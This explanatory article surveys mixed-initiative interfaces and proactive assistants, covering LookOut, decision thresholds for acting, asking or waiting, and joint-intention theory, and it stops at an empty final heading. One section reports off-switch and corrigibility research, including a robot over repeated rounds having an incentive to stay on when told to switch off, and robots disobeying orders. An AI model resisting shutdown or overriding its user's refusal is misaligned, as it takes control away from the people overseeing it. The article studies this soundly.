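# Mixed-initiative interaction and proactive dialogue: how assistants negotiate decisions with people to avoid failures

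## What mixed initiative and proactive dialogue mean

In mixed-initiative interaction, a person and a computer system work together, and either can take the next step by asking a question, making a proposal or acting. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang and Arkin, 2015) traces the first known use of the term to 1970, when Carbonell applied it to a teaching program that held a dialogue with its students. Researchers have since extended it to planning software, search engines, robots and office assistants. Proactive dialogue is the part of this joint work in which the system, without being asked, raises a decision it is about to make so that the person can correct it before it takes effect.

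*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program for Microsoft Outlook that helped users schedule appointments from their email. When a message suggested a talk "sometime tomorrow afternoon", LookOut could wait for the user to act, ask whether they wanted an appointment, or make one itself. Making the appointment saved the user from opening the calendar, finding the day and typing in the details, but it left a false entry if they meant to decline. Asking first guarded against that mistake but interrupted the user's reading. Waiting avoided the interruption but gave no help if the user did want the appointment. LookOut chose among these options by estimating how likely the user was to want the service and what drawbacks each choice would have.

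### Direct manipulation against agents

LookOut grew out of a dispute about what interfaces should be. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated it publicly twice in early 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which the user points at visible objects, acts on them in small reversible steps and sees each result at once. His FilmFinder plotted some 1,500 films by year and popularity, and the user dragged sliders to narrow them to a handful. A similar display of 4,700 young offenders' cases showed odd lines of dots that his group first took for a bug. Clicking on the dots showed that they represented young people from one county who had all been brought in on the same day on the same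 narcotics charge. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate such patterns. His underlying concern was responsibility. He held that people who can predict what their software will do are willing to answer for the outcome, and that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents obscures the fact that programmers or operators cause computer failures.

Maes wanted people to be able to delegate tasks to agents, by which she meant software that learns its user's habits and interests, acts on them without waiting for a command, and keeps running while the user does something else. Letizia, built in her laboratory, followed links from the current web page to look for subjects its user often read about. Kasbah sold second-hand goods. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and take up to two months to sell it. Maes argued that growing complexity made delegation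 necessary, because the Web had no overall structure and changed all the time, most of its users had no training, and they had more and more things to keep track of. She also argued that a better interface would not remove the need for help, because there are some jobs people don't want to do, and gave the example that she would not repair her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface.

Maes and Shneiderman disagreed partly because they were looking at different work. Maes pointed out that Shneiderman studied professionals with well-organised data, while she studied casual users facing a disorderly Web. She had also picked tasks in which errors do little harm, such as recommending web pages. When a member of the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems, she said she had been working on less critical applications. Shneiderman replied that operators who cannot predict an automatic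 system tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it could have helped them. Neither answer covers software that takes consequential actions for untrained people.

At the second debate, Alan Wexelblat took pictures with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a kind of agent. Nearly all of them came out blurred because the camera focused on whatever was at the centre of the frame, which was a poster behind the speakers. Wexelblat did not know that it worked this way. Shneiderman put some of the blame on himself for giving no instructions, some on the photographer, and perhaps some on the manufacturer for a design that failed to give suitable feedback.

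By the end, the two positions were closer. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said that users must be able to understand an agent and to bypass it. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting that adaptive machinery could be useful below the surface if the visible interface stayed predictable. Someone in the audience asked whether the two approaches would ever be combined.

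Horvitz proposed such a coupling two years later. He argued that interface agents guessed badly at what users wanted, acted at bad moments, did not adequately weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting, and gave users too few ways to guide them or repair their results. He therefore added automation to an ordinary interface that users could still operate by hand, and made every automatic service easy to start, dismiss and edit. One of his twelve principles says that a system uncertain about its user's intentions should be able to ask, while taking into account how much a needless question would bother the user. Another says that a system should do less, correctly, rather than do more on a guess. When LookOut could not work out a day and time from a message, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. This coupling saves users less work than Maes hoped, since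 they still have to look at the result, but it keeps mistakes visible and easy to undo.

### Who steers the talk and who does the work

Initiative means control over the next step. Cohen and colleagues, whose definitions Jiang and Arkin collect, distinguished controlling the flow of a conversation from exercising the power to perform a task. A person or system can do one without the other. A telephone system that asks a caller for the size, topping and crust of a pizza controls the whole conversation, but the caller makes every decision about the pizza. Software that enters an appointment without any conversation has taken the initiative only in the task.

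Much research on dialogue uses "mixed initiative" in the conversational sense. Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones, in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation*, use a pizza order as their example. The system asks for a size, the caller answers "sausage", and the system records the topping and returns to the question of size. The caller has briefly taken control of the conversation. If callers may give the three answers in any order and grouping, the conversation can run in 13 different ways, whereas a rigid questionnaire permits only one. Search research uses the term similarly. Zamani, Trippas and colleagues (2023), in *Conversational Information Seeking*, adopt a description of conversational systems in which system and user can each take the initiative at different times. Ferguson and Allen (2005), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving*, also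 require that goals can come from either the user or the system.

Chu-Carroll and Brown (1997) argued in *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* that describing how people work together requires tracking more than who leads the conversation. For example, if the email assistant reports that the user is busy at three o'clock, it steers the conversation without proposing a solution. If it proposes four o'clock instead, it also contributes to the task. A clarifying question about what the person wants takes control of the conversation for a turn but leaves the decision with the person, so asking is the cautious choice when a wrong action would have serious consequences.

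Jiang and Arkin analyse the task sense of initiative by dividing a job into goal setting, planning and execution, and checking at which of these stages both parties may take over. In the email case, the stages would be deciding that there should be a meeting, picking the hour and making the entry. If the user always does the first two and the software always does the third, they have merely divided the labour. On this strict definition, initiative is mixed only where each side has the authority to take control from the other. Jiang and Arkin complain that many robots described as mixed-initiative don't meet this definition, because only the operator can take control from the other. Their standard suits a rescue robot whose operator may be exhausted. It is debatable whether anyone would want an office assistant to meet it in full, and most of the systems relevant here only propose actions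 or act in ways the user can reverse.

James Allen of the University of Rochester sorted these possibilities into four levels, in an essay that forms part of Allen, Guinn and Horvitz (1999), *Mixed-initiative interaction*:

- **Unsolicited reporting.** Either party volunteers information out of turn. The assistant mentions, while the user is writing a reply, that tomorrow afternoon is already full.
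- **Subdialogue initiation.** Either party opens a side conversation, usually to clear something up, and then returns to the main one. The assistant asks which of two people called Anna the message means.
- **Fixed subtask initiative.** The system has charge of certain subtasks that the parties settled beforehand, such as finding free hours, and the person keeps the rest.
- **Negotiated initiative.** The parties work out between themselves, as the job goes on, who should lead.

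Ramakrishnan and colleagues illustrate negotiated initiative with a husband and wife who both have news. The husband asks his wife whether she would like to go first. This form comes closest to Allen's general idea of mixed initiative, in which nobody assigns the roles in advance and each party does what it can do best. It also demands the most of a system, which must estimate its own competence and the other party's. Chu-Carroll and Brown recount that an earlier dialogue system by Smith and Hipp avoided this difficulty by fixing the degree of initiative at the outset. Guinn's 1996 system let the degree of initiative change during the conversation, partly according to which party was more competent at the current subtask.

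### How much the system takes on

Allen's levels describe how control passes back and forth, but not the system's level of autonomy, which is how much of a decision it makes without the person. The standard scale of autonomy comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who distinguished ten levels, from a machine that offers no assistance to one that acts entirely by itself. Isbell and Pierce later applied the idea to everyday computing and reduced the scale to five levels, which *The Role of Trust in Proactive Conversational Assistants* (Kraus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) describes.

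At the lowest level of assistant initiative, the user does everything. At the next level, the assistant gives an alert, such as a blinking light in the corner of the screen, which signals that something needs attention but not what. With a notification, the assistant identifies what needs attention, such as a message that seems to propose a meeting. With a suggestion, it offers options, such as three free hours to choose from. At the highest level, the assistant handles the matter for the user.

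The last two steps are far apart. LookOut, for example, could prepare a tentative appointment and display it for the user to correct and save, which is more than a suggestion but much less than full automation. Kraus and colleagues use four kinds of system move (None, Notification, Suggestion and Intervention). In the strongest, Intervention, the system acts and explains. A system doesn't have to stay at one level. It may book a routine call by itself and, a minute later, ask before moving a meeting with eight people.

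### Proactive dialogue and the failures it should prevent

Much of the literature uses "proactive" loosely. Kraus and colleagues found it applied to systems that change the subject to keep a chat going, to recommendation, and to a timetable service that adds the arrival time when a traveller has asked only about the departure. They define proactive dialogue more narrowly, as the means of "communicating and negotiating a system's decision process" in a mixed-initiative system to minimise the risk that the system fails. Negotiating a decision here means presenting it with its reasons while the person can still accept, change or reject it.

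Their reason is that a system higher on the five-step scale does more without being asked, so it takes more control and responsibility from the user and has more chances to act against the user's goal without confirmation. Kraus and colleagues add that this is why most applications in the field have kept to notifications and suggestions, whose drawbacks and benefits are easier to control.

The argument is plausible, but it covers only wrong actions. A system with less autonomy will act wrongly less often but leave more undone, so the total risk may not fall. The definition includes the dialogue's purpose, but the dialogue may not achieve it. The system can ask a question at a bad moment, and a person in a hurry can approve a bad proposal. Accepting a wrong proposal is called over-reliance, and it lets through the errors that negotiation should prevent.

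Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) raise a different objection in *Position*, a conceptual paper on proactive AI agents. They argue that mixed-initiative systems regulate who acts and when within a given understanding of the task, but rarely check whether that understanding is missing something. An assistant may carefully negotiate whether a meeting should be at three or four o'clock when the user's real problem is that a colleague who should attend wasn't invited. Dialogue can correct such an omission only if the user or the assistant thinks to mention it. The paper also argues that acting early can make matters worse, because it changes the situation and so removes the evidence that the system had misunderstood.

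A system failure is an action, or a failure to act, that goes against the person's goal or spoils the joint task. Horvitz's analysis of the email case includes three kinds. The assistant may take a wrong action, such as booking a meeting the user did not want. It may miss a chance to help by doing nothing when the user would have welcomed the appointment. Or it may interrupt needlessly by asking about a meeting when the user wasn't considering one and was busy with something else. Reducing one kind of failure can increase another, since an assistant that asks more often will make fewer wrong bookings but interrupt more people.

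A fourth kind builds up over time, as people lose trust in the system. Trust here means a person's attitude that the system will help achieve their goal when the outcome is uncertain. People who lose that trust stop using the system, however capable it is. Kraus and colleagues cite fire detectors, which people may disregard after too many false alarms even though a real fire could follow, and Microsoft's Office assistant Clippit, whose badly timed offers of help drove users away. Needless interruptions then lead to missed help, because a system that people have rejected can't assist them even when it would have been right.

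Researchers have studied whether proactive dialogue lowers these risks by running experiments with people, training assistants on simulated users, and testing language-model agents, which use a large language model to plan and carry out steps with tools. Usage records, field studies, surveys and reported failures show how assistants perform outside the laboratory.

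## The decision theory of acting, asking and waiting

Horvitz used decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, to determine whether an assistant should act, ask or wait. The system picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

### The twelve principles

Horvitz included this rule among twelve principles for interfaces that combine automation with manual control. One of them is that any automated service must give users real value over what they could do by hand.

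Four principles govern when a system should step in. It should account for its uncertainty about the user's goals. It should consider what the user is paying attention to and whether help would be less distracting later. It should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting, given its uncertainty about those goals. When a doubt matters, it should ask the user about it, provided the benefit of asking outweighs the bother to the user.

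Another four principles limit the damage from wrong guesses, which Horvitz expected any such system to make. Users should be able to quickly start the service when the system fails to offer it and stop it when they don't want it. An unwanted offer should be easy to dismiss and should disappear by itself after a while. The system should attempt something less precise when it is less sure, and users should be able to complete or correct whatever it produces.

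The remaining three concern working together over time. An assistant should have the manners people expect of a helpful colleague, remember recent exchanges so that users can refer back to them, and keep learning about its users by observing their work.

### How LookOut estimated what the user wanted

LookOut estimated the probability, p, that a user who had just opened a message had the goal of seeing the calendar or making an appointment. It based this estimate on the text of the message, using a linear support vector machine. This method learns from examples already sorted into two groups, giving each text feature a weight so that the gap between the groups is as wide as possible. Horvitz's group first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and added text features tailored to the task. LookOut continued to collect examples in use. If the user opened the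 calendar within a set time of reading a message, it stored that message as relevant.

If p was high enough, or the user agreed to the service, LookOut analysed the message again to find a date and time. It counted from the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today, and it had rules for vaguer expressions such as "grab lunch" or "within a couple of weeks". When the text didn't make the hour clear, LookOut instead opened a wider calendar view of a day, a week or a month, and even a wrong guess left the user in roughly the right part of the calendar.

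LookOut also modelled when to offer help. Horvitz's group recorded how long several users spent on a message before opening the scheduling service themselves. The delay, a matter of seconds, followed an S-shaped curve as messages got longer, rising slowly for short messages, steeply for medium-length ones and hardly at all beyond a certain length. LookOut used this curve to wait until the user had probably finished reading before making its offer. Users could also set a fixed delay or have LookOut learn their own reading habits.

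In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud and listened for the answer. How long it waited depended on p, and it waited longer if it heard "hmmm". If no answer came, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

### Three options and two thresholds

Horvitz's derivation starts with acting and waiting. The user either has the goal or doesn't, and the system either acts or doesn't, which makes four outcomes, each with a utility u. If "wanted" means that the user has the goal, the expected utilities are:

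EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

EU(wait) = p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

Each is a straight line when plotted against p. The lines cross at a threshold probability, where the two options are equally good. The system should wait below this threshold and act above it.

Suppose that, on Horvitz's scale from zero to one, making an appointment is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if they don't, while waiting is worth 0.2 if they want it, since they can still make it by hand, and 0.8 if they don't. If p is the probability that the user wants the appointment, acting is worth p on average and waiting is worth 0.8 − 0.6p. The two are equal at p = 0.5.

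Asking adds a third line, because Horvitz gives dialogue its own pair of utilities, one for when the user has the goal and one for when they don't. A natural way to set them is to assume that the user answers correctly, the system does what the user says, and the interruption lowers utility by 0.2 through lost time, effort and attention. Asking then has a utility of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if the user wants the appointment and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 if not.

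| Option | User wants the appointment | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ask, then do as told | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The expected utility of asking is 0.8p + 0.6(1 − p), or 0.6 + 0.2p. This equals the value of waiting, 0.8 − 0.6p, when p = 0.25, and the value of acting, p, when p = 0.75. The system should therefore wait below 0.25, ask between 0.25 and 0.75, and act above 0.75. At p = 0.5, where the system is most uncertain, asking is worth 0.7, while acting and waiting are each worth 0.5.

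The same result follows from three quantities: the loss c from interrupting the user, the loss M from missing a chance to help (here 1 − 0.2 = 0.8) and the loss W from a wrong action (here 0.8 − 0 = 0.8). Asking is better than waiting when p × M is greater than c, because it avoids M whenever the user has the goal. Asking is better than acting when (1 − p) × W is greater than c, because it avoids W whenever the user doesn't have the goal. The system should therefore ask when p lies between c/M and 1 − c/W.

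Changing one value at a time moves these limits as follows.

| Change to the example | Wait below | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Interruption costs 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Interruption costs 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unwanted action is worth −1 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Unwanted action is worth 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| User answers wrongly one time in five | 0.45 | 0.55 |

As interruption becomes more costly, the range in which asking is best shrinks from both ends, and at a cost of 0.4 it has gone. From then on the system should only ever act or wait. Greater harm from a wrong action leaves the lower limit alone and raises the upper one, so the system should go on asking until it is about 89% sure. (A value of −1 lies outside Horvitz's scale, but the limits depend only on the ratios c/M and c/W, so stretching the scale to fit changes nothing.)

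A value of 0.5 for an unwanted action represents one that the user can discard with a click. The system hardly needs to ask in this case, because acting and letting the user correct the result is nearly as safe and takes less of their time. Making actions easy to dismiss and correct, as Horvitz's principles recommend, therefore changes what the system should do as well as helping users recover from errors.

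Wrong answers reduce the benefit of a question but not the burden it puts on the user. If users answer wrongly one time in five, asking is worth 0.64 when they want the appointment and 0.44 when they don't, so asking is best only when the probability that they want it is between 0.45 and 0.55. If one answer in four is wrong, asking is never best. If one answer in five is wrong and an unwanted action is worth −1, asking is best between 0.56 and about 0.78. Below 0.56 the system should keep quiet, because a mistaken "yes" would trigger a harmful action. Higher stakes are therefore a reason to ask more only if people give reliable answers.

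Horvitz expected the utilities to shift with the situation. An unwanted action is worse for a user absorbed in another task, which raises the threshold for acting. A larger screen lowers the threshold because a needless calendar window covers less of what the user is looking at. Being in a hurry also lowers it because the user loses more when help fails to arrive. LookOut came with default utilities, which users could replace, or they could set the two thresholds directly. Setting a threshold also expresses a preference about outcomes, since telling the system to act only above a probability of 0.9 implies that a wrong appointment is ten times as bad as a question.

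### What an answer is worth

LookOut had only one question to ask. A system with many possible questions can judge each by its value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to improve the decision. To calculate it, the system works out the best decision after each possible answer and averages the values of those decisions, weighted by how likely each answer is. It then subtracts the value of the best decision it could make now. The question is worth asking if the result outweighs the burden of interrupting the user.

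In the LookOut example at p = 0.5, the best decision without asking is worth 0.5. After a correct answer, the system will either make a wanted appointment, worth 1, or rightly do nothing, worth 0.8, for an average of 0.9. The value of information is therefore 0.4, twice the 0.2 penalty for asking. At p = 0.9, a correct answer raises the expected value only from 0.9 to 0.98. This gain of 0.08 is less than the penalty, so the system should act without asking.

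An answer has value only if it could change what the system does. If LookOut would book the appointment whatever the user said, asking would only interrupt them. Value of information is therefore a different test from asking whenever the system is unsure. A system may be very unsure whether its user prefers a blue or a green calendar entry and still have no good reason to ask.

In *A Computational Architecture for Conversation* (1999), Horvitz and Tim Paek applied the idea to an automated receptionist for the front desks of Microsoft's buildings. The system inferred visitors' goals from their words and visual evidence, using probability models arranged in levels from broad kinds of request to specific ones. It used value of information to choose its questions, and expected utility to decide when to move to a more detailed level and when to go back.

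In an invented example, a receptionist infers from a visitor's remark that they want the campus shuttle with probability 0.5, a taxi with probability 0.4 and walking directions with probability 0.1. The right service is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so guessing now is worth 0.5 on average. Asking "Do you need transport?" raises the probability of providing the right service only to 0.6, because a "yes" doesn't distinguish the shuttle from a taxi. Asking "Would you like the shuttle?" raises it to 0.9. If each question reduces the total value by 0.2, only the shuttle question is worth asking, because it gains 0.4 and the other gains 0.1. If the visitor says no to the shuttle, a taxi is 80% likely. A second question could then gain at most 0.2, no more than the reduction for asking it, so the receptionist can call the taxi.

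*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calculation to language-model agents, and the model itself estimates the probabilities and the likely answers.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Roughly, a decision-maker can always ignore what it has learnt and act as it would have anyway, so the information can't leave it worse off on average. The theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility, is certain to revise its probabilities correctly, and loses no options by learning. Neth points out that a system designed to give special weight to worst cases may reasonably refuse even free information, because the evidence could mislead it.

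### What the calculation takes for granted

This argument is about which option is best given certain numbers, and it doesn't show that people who use such a system get more done or suffer fewer mistakes. Horvitz gathered data on when several users preferred to receive the service, but he reported no trial comparing people who had LookOut with people who didn't.

The calculation needs utilities, but few users could say what an interruption is worth on a scale from zero to one. A ratio is easier to give. If a user would accept five needless questions to avoid one wrong booking, that ratio is enough to set the upper limit at 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. But the ratio would differ between a quiet afternoon and the last minutes before a deadline, and most people would leave the defaults alone, so the designer would end up deciding how often to interrupt them. Horvitz's model also uses only the user's own utilities,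 so if the appointment affects eight other people, their inconvenience counts only as far as the user cares about it.

The probabilities must also be calibrated, meaning that about three quarters of the messages given a probability of 0.75 should lead to an appointment. Half the messages in LookOut's first training set were relevant, and real inboxes may be quite different. If only one message in ten concerns scheduling, a program whose estimates are still based on an even split will give 0.75 to a message whose true probability is 0.25. With the values in the example, that puts the program at the threshold for acting without asking when it should be at the threshold for asking at all. Designers can correct for this if they know the true proportion. Horvitz doesn't report how closely LookOut's probabilities matched what users then did.

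Finally, the rule treats each decision separately, but the fifth question in an hour may annoy the user more than the first. If the penalty for asking starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.05 with each question, it reaches 0.4 by the fifth, and in the example no probability would justify asking. Looking only one question ahead can also make a system stop asking too soon. If an assistant needs both a date and a city to book a hotel, neither answer alone is enough, so it may judge that neither question is worth asking, even when asking both would be.

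### When the person may be wrong

The most detailed theoretical work on the person's competence comes from research on whether a robot would let someone switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) considered a robot that aims to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain how much the person would gain or lose from an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) stress in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the model covers any case in which a system can leave a decision to a person. An assistant that proposes an appointment and waits for a yes or no is one such case.

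Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, illustrates it with an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice, and Neth works through the figures. As far as the assistant can tell, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. The average is 10, so booking is better than doing nothing. If the assistant asks first, Alice will refuse in the 40% of cases where the booking would make her worse off and accept in the other 60%, where it is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

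Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the person always chooses correctly and asking has no downside, deferring to them is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the system is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The gain can be tiny, though. If the possible values run from −10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so booking outright is better if interrupting her loses more than half a point.

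Deferring to a person is less valuable when the person makes mistakes. Suppose Alice is equally likely to answer wrongly whether or not she would like the hotel. In the −40 to 60 case, asking is better than booking until she is wrong about 31% of the time. In the −10 to 90 case, Neth calculates that the limit is about 1.2%. A confident system gains little from an answer, so even rare mistakes cancel the benefit.

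Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a formula for a person whose errors are more likely when less is at stake. It applies when the system's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Incentive to defer = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value to them rises, so it measures how well their choices track their interests. C is the probability that they overrule the system's best guess. The σ² × S term grows with the system's uncertainty and the person's reliability. The |μ| × C term is the expected loss if the person overruled the system at random. If the person decides by tossing a coin, S is zero and C is one half, so deferring loses half the value the system could have secured by following its own estimate.

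The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

A user who approves everything poses a different problem, because their "yes" carries no information. Asking them leads to the same result as acting without asking, but also interrupts them. If the designers assumed that users answer carefully, the system will keep asking and treat each approval as a safeguard. This is an extreme form of over-reliance, and how close real users come to it is a question for experiments.

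Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should represent the system's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident system is hard to correct and an underconfident one is of little use. Published replies have mostly asked what happens when the system's own model is wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that the guarantee depends on the system having the right prior beliefs about what people value, and preferred a guarantee that would hold as long as a single small, verified module worked. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.) An ordinary assistant could apply that advice by following a fixed rule never to delete anything without confirmation, whatever probability it has calculated.

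Neth makes a related point about answers that may be wrong. The off-switch game was attractive because the system would defer even if its designers specified people's preferences incorrectly. But once the system allows for misleading answers, whether it defers depends on its prior beliefs about those preferences, which are probably just as hard to specify correctly.

He also separates deferring from learning. A system that defers does what the person says, while one that only learns from the answer may still act after a "no". In the LookOut example, if p = 0.9 and the user answers wrongly one time in five, the probability that the user wants the appointment is still about 0.69 after a "no", and the system still calculates that acting is the better choice. This satisfies Good's theorem, because listening did no harm. But the system has not negotiated the decision, because the user refused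 the appointment and got it anyway.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) examined how far a system should trust its own estimate over an instruction. They proved that if a person sometimes gives poor orders, a robot that infers the person's preferences from those orders, using a correct model, does better on average than one that obeys every order. The advantage can disappear when the model is wrong. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out things the person cared about obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more often and still did better than the blindly obedient one. The paper recommends erring on the side of obedience while models of people remain imperfect. That seems right for office assistants, which know only a small part of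 what their users care about.

The original game also lasts for one round and lets the robot ask questions without penalty. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes both assumptions. With 100 rounds, a robot told to "switch off" after its first proposal has a reason to stay on, because one of its other actions may be welcome. Adding a third reply, "wait", removes this problem, because the person can then reject one proposal without ending the work, and "switch off" means only that the robot should stop altogether. An assistant's users also need separate ways to say "not that time, try another" and "leave my calendar alone".

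Freedman and Gleave also expect people to make more mistakes when they judge long, complicated plans. Breaking a plan into small steps makes each answer more reliable but requires more questions. They imagine a household robot that asks for approval before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would need so much attention that it would be practically useless. They would prefer a robot that asks only when it is really uncertain, which again requires calibrated probabilities.

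Even a person who reasons perfectly can give a bad answer if the assistant knows something they don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with code for deleting files. The user knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the right code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Old code fails harmlessly on the new version, for a payoff of −1, but new code crashes a computer running the old version, for a payoff of −5.

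If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?" and says no more, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only before running new code. Always asking is the best policy in this example only if the assistant also says which version the code is for. The user can then approve exactly the two combinations that work, which raises the average to 2.

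## How a system explains and negotiates a decision in dialogue

In the file-deleting example, the user could choose correctly only after the assistant said which version its code was for. A bare yes-or-no question leaves out such facts. In a negotiation, the system also gives its reasons and shows how sure it is, and the person can propose an alternative.

Suppose the email assistant has guessed who should attend a meeting, on which day and at what hour, and each guess has an independent 90% chance of being right. All three are right about 73% of the time. If the user can only accept or reject the booking, the assistant can't tell from a rejection which detail to change, because each is still about 63% likely to be right. A user who can say "four o'clock, not three" can correct the time in one turn. If the assistant also explains that it picked three o'clock because the calendar is empty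 then, the user can point out that the calendar doesn't show the school run.

Much of the theory behind such exchanges dates from the 1990s and began with conversations between people.

### How control of a conversation changes hands

Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, applied a set of rules for telling who controls a conversation at any moment. Whittaker and Phil Stenton had proposed the rules two years earlier. Control depends on the type of utterance:

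| Utterance | Who controls the conversation |
|---|---|
| Assertion (states a fact) | The speaker, unless it answers a question |
| Command (tries to get something done, even indirectly) | The speaker |
| Question (asks for information) | The speaker, unless it responds to a question or command |
| Prompt ("yeah", "okay", "uh-huh") | The listener |

If the assistant asks which Anna the user means and the user replies "Anna from accounts", the assistant keeps control of the conversation. If the user adds "and make it an hour", control passes to the user because that is a command.

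A speaker can give up control with a prompt, or repeat or sum up what they have said to signal that they have nothing to add. Otherwise the listener has to interrupt to take control. Walker and Whittaker counted these changes of control in 1,862 turns of dialogue from a radio phone-in about money, calls to a software help desk, and sessions in which an instructor told an apprentice, by telephone or keyboard, how to put together a plastic water pump.

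In the advice calls, the experts controlled 60% of the turns when the subject was money and 51% when it was software, but the instructors in the pump sessions controlled 91%. Summaries accounted for about a quarter of the changes of control in the advice calls and only 6% or 7% in the pump sessions. Apprentices in the pump sessions mostly had to interrupt to take control. They made 73% of the interruptions, while clients made 29% in the advice calls.

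Walker and Whittaker attribute the difference to what each side thought the other knew. In an advice call, both people expect the client to supply facts that the expert lacks, so each lets the other contribute. In a pump session, both sides assumed that the instructor already knew enough, but the instructor could not see the state of the pump. In one session, the instructor said where an elbow joint should go, and the apprentice interrupted to say that it didn't fit tightly at all. When an assistant issues one step after another, its user may likewise have the one fact that shows the plan is failing, and have to interrupt to report it.

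The paper also says that a listener must interrupt if they know a relevant fact that the speaker has wrong or doesn't know, if they see an obstacle to the proposed plan, if part of the plan has already been carried out, or if they find the speaker's words ambiguous. If everyone follows this rule, silence means agreement. That is a strong assumption to build into software, because people also stay silent when they are distracted or don't know enough to spot a mistake. A system that treats such silence as consent will act on a plan that nobody has checked. The paper's percentages also come from only 24 dialogues, all between people, so they may not carry over to conversations with assistants.

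### What partners have to tell each other

The duty to interrupt makes sense only if both sides are committed to the joint task. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) works out what that commitment involves, using the example of two drivers. A leads the way until B knows how to get home. Suppose each merely intends to do his part for as long as the other does. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the goal, and he can speed off and leave B puzzled. If B recognises the way, he can pull over to enjoy the scenery without telling A. The joint task can fail even when both drivers are considerate, because B may see A make a turn, wrongly conclude that A is lost, and make other plans.

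The paper's solution is a joint persistent goal. Two partners have one when they mutually believe that a goal p has not yet been achieved and that both of them want it. (To believe something mutually, each must believe it, believe that the other believes it, and so on.) Until they mutually believe that p has been achieved, that it never can be, or that the reason for it has gone, each partner must be in one of these states:

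- They don't believe that p has been achieved, and want to achieve it.
- They believe that p has been achieved, and want this to be mutually believed.
- They believe that p can never be achieved, and want this to be mutually believed.

A partner who privately discovers that the goal is out of reach may stop pursuing it, but must then try to let the other know. Levesque and colleagues prove this assuming that the partner doesn't later change their mind and can always get the message through.

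If an assistant tries to book a particular restaurant for a user, finds it closed that evening and stops without saying so, the user will still expect a table. Under this theory, the assistant must report the failure. It must also report success, or the user may make a second booking. The proof leaves out the disruption a message causes the user, which Horvitz's calculation would include, but a report of failure will usually be worth the interruption because the user is relying on the result.

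Partners also need to agree on certain things before they act. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) describes Kate and Dan making dinner. (This is Sarit Kraus, not the Matthias Kraus cited below.) Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes lasagne, and they make dessert together. They must both know how they will make the dessert. Neither needs the details of the other's dish, but they have to speak up if they both need the same pan at the same time.

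In general, to have a collaborative plan, partners must mutually believe in a recipe, a way of doing the task that may still have gaps. Each must also intend that the whole task gets done and that the other succeeds in their part, and each step must have an individual or joint plan. An earlier version of the theory, by Grosz and Candace Sidner, lacked the commitment to a partner's success. Levesque and colleagues had criticised that version because it let the drivers abandon each other.

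Grosz and Kraus intended their theory as a specification for designers, and it suggests a test for what an assistant should bring up. A travel assistant should mention that the cheaper flight lands after the user's first meeting, because the booking conflicts with the meeting. It needn't report which website it searched first, since that concerns only its own part of the work.

### Proposing, evaluating and modifying a plan

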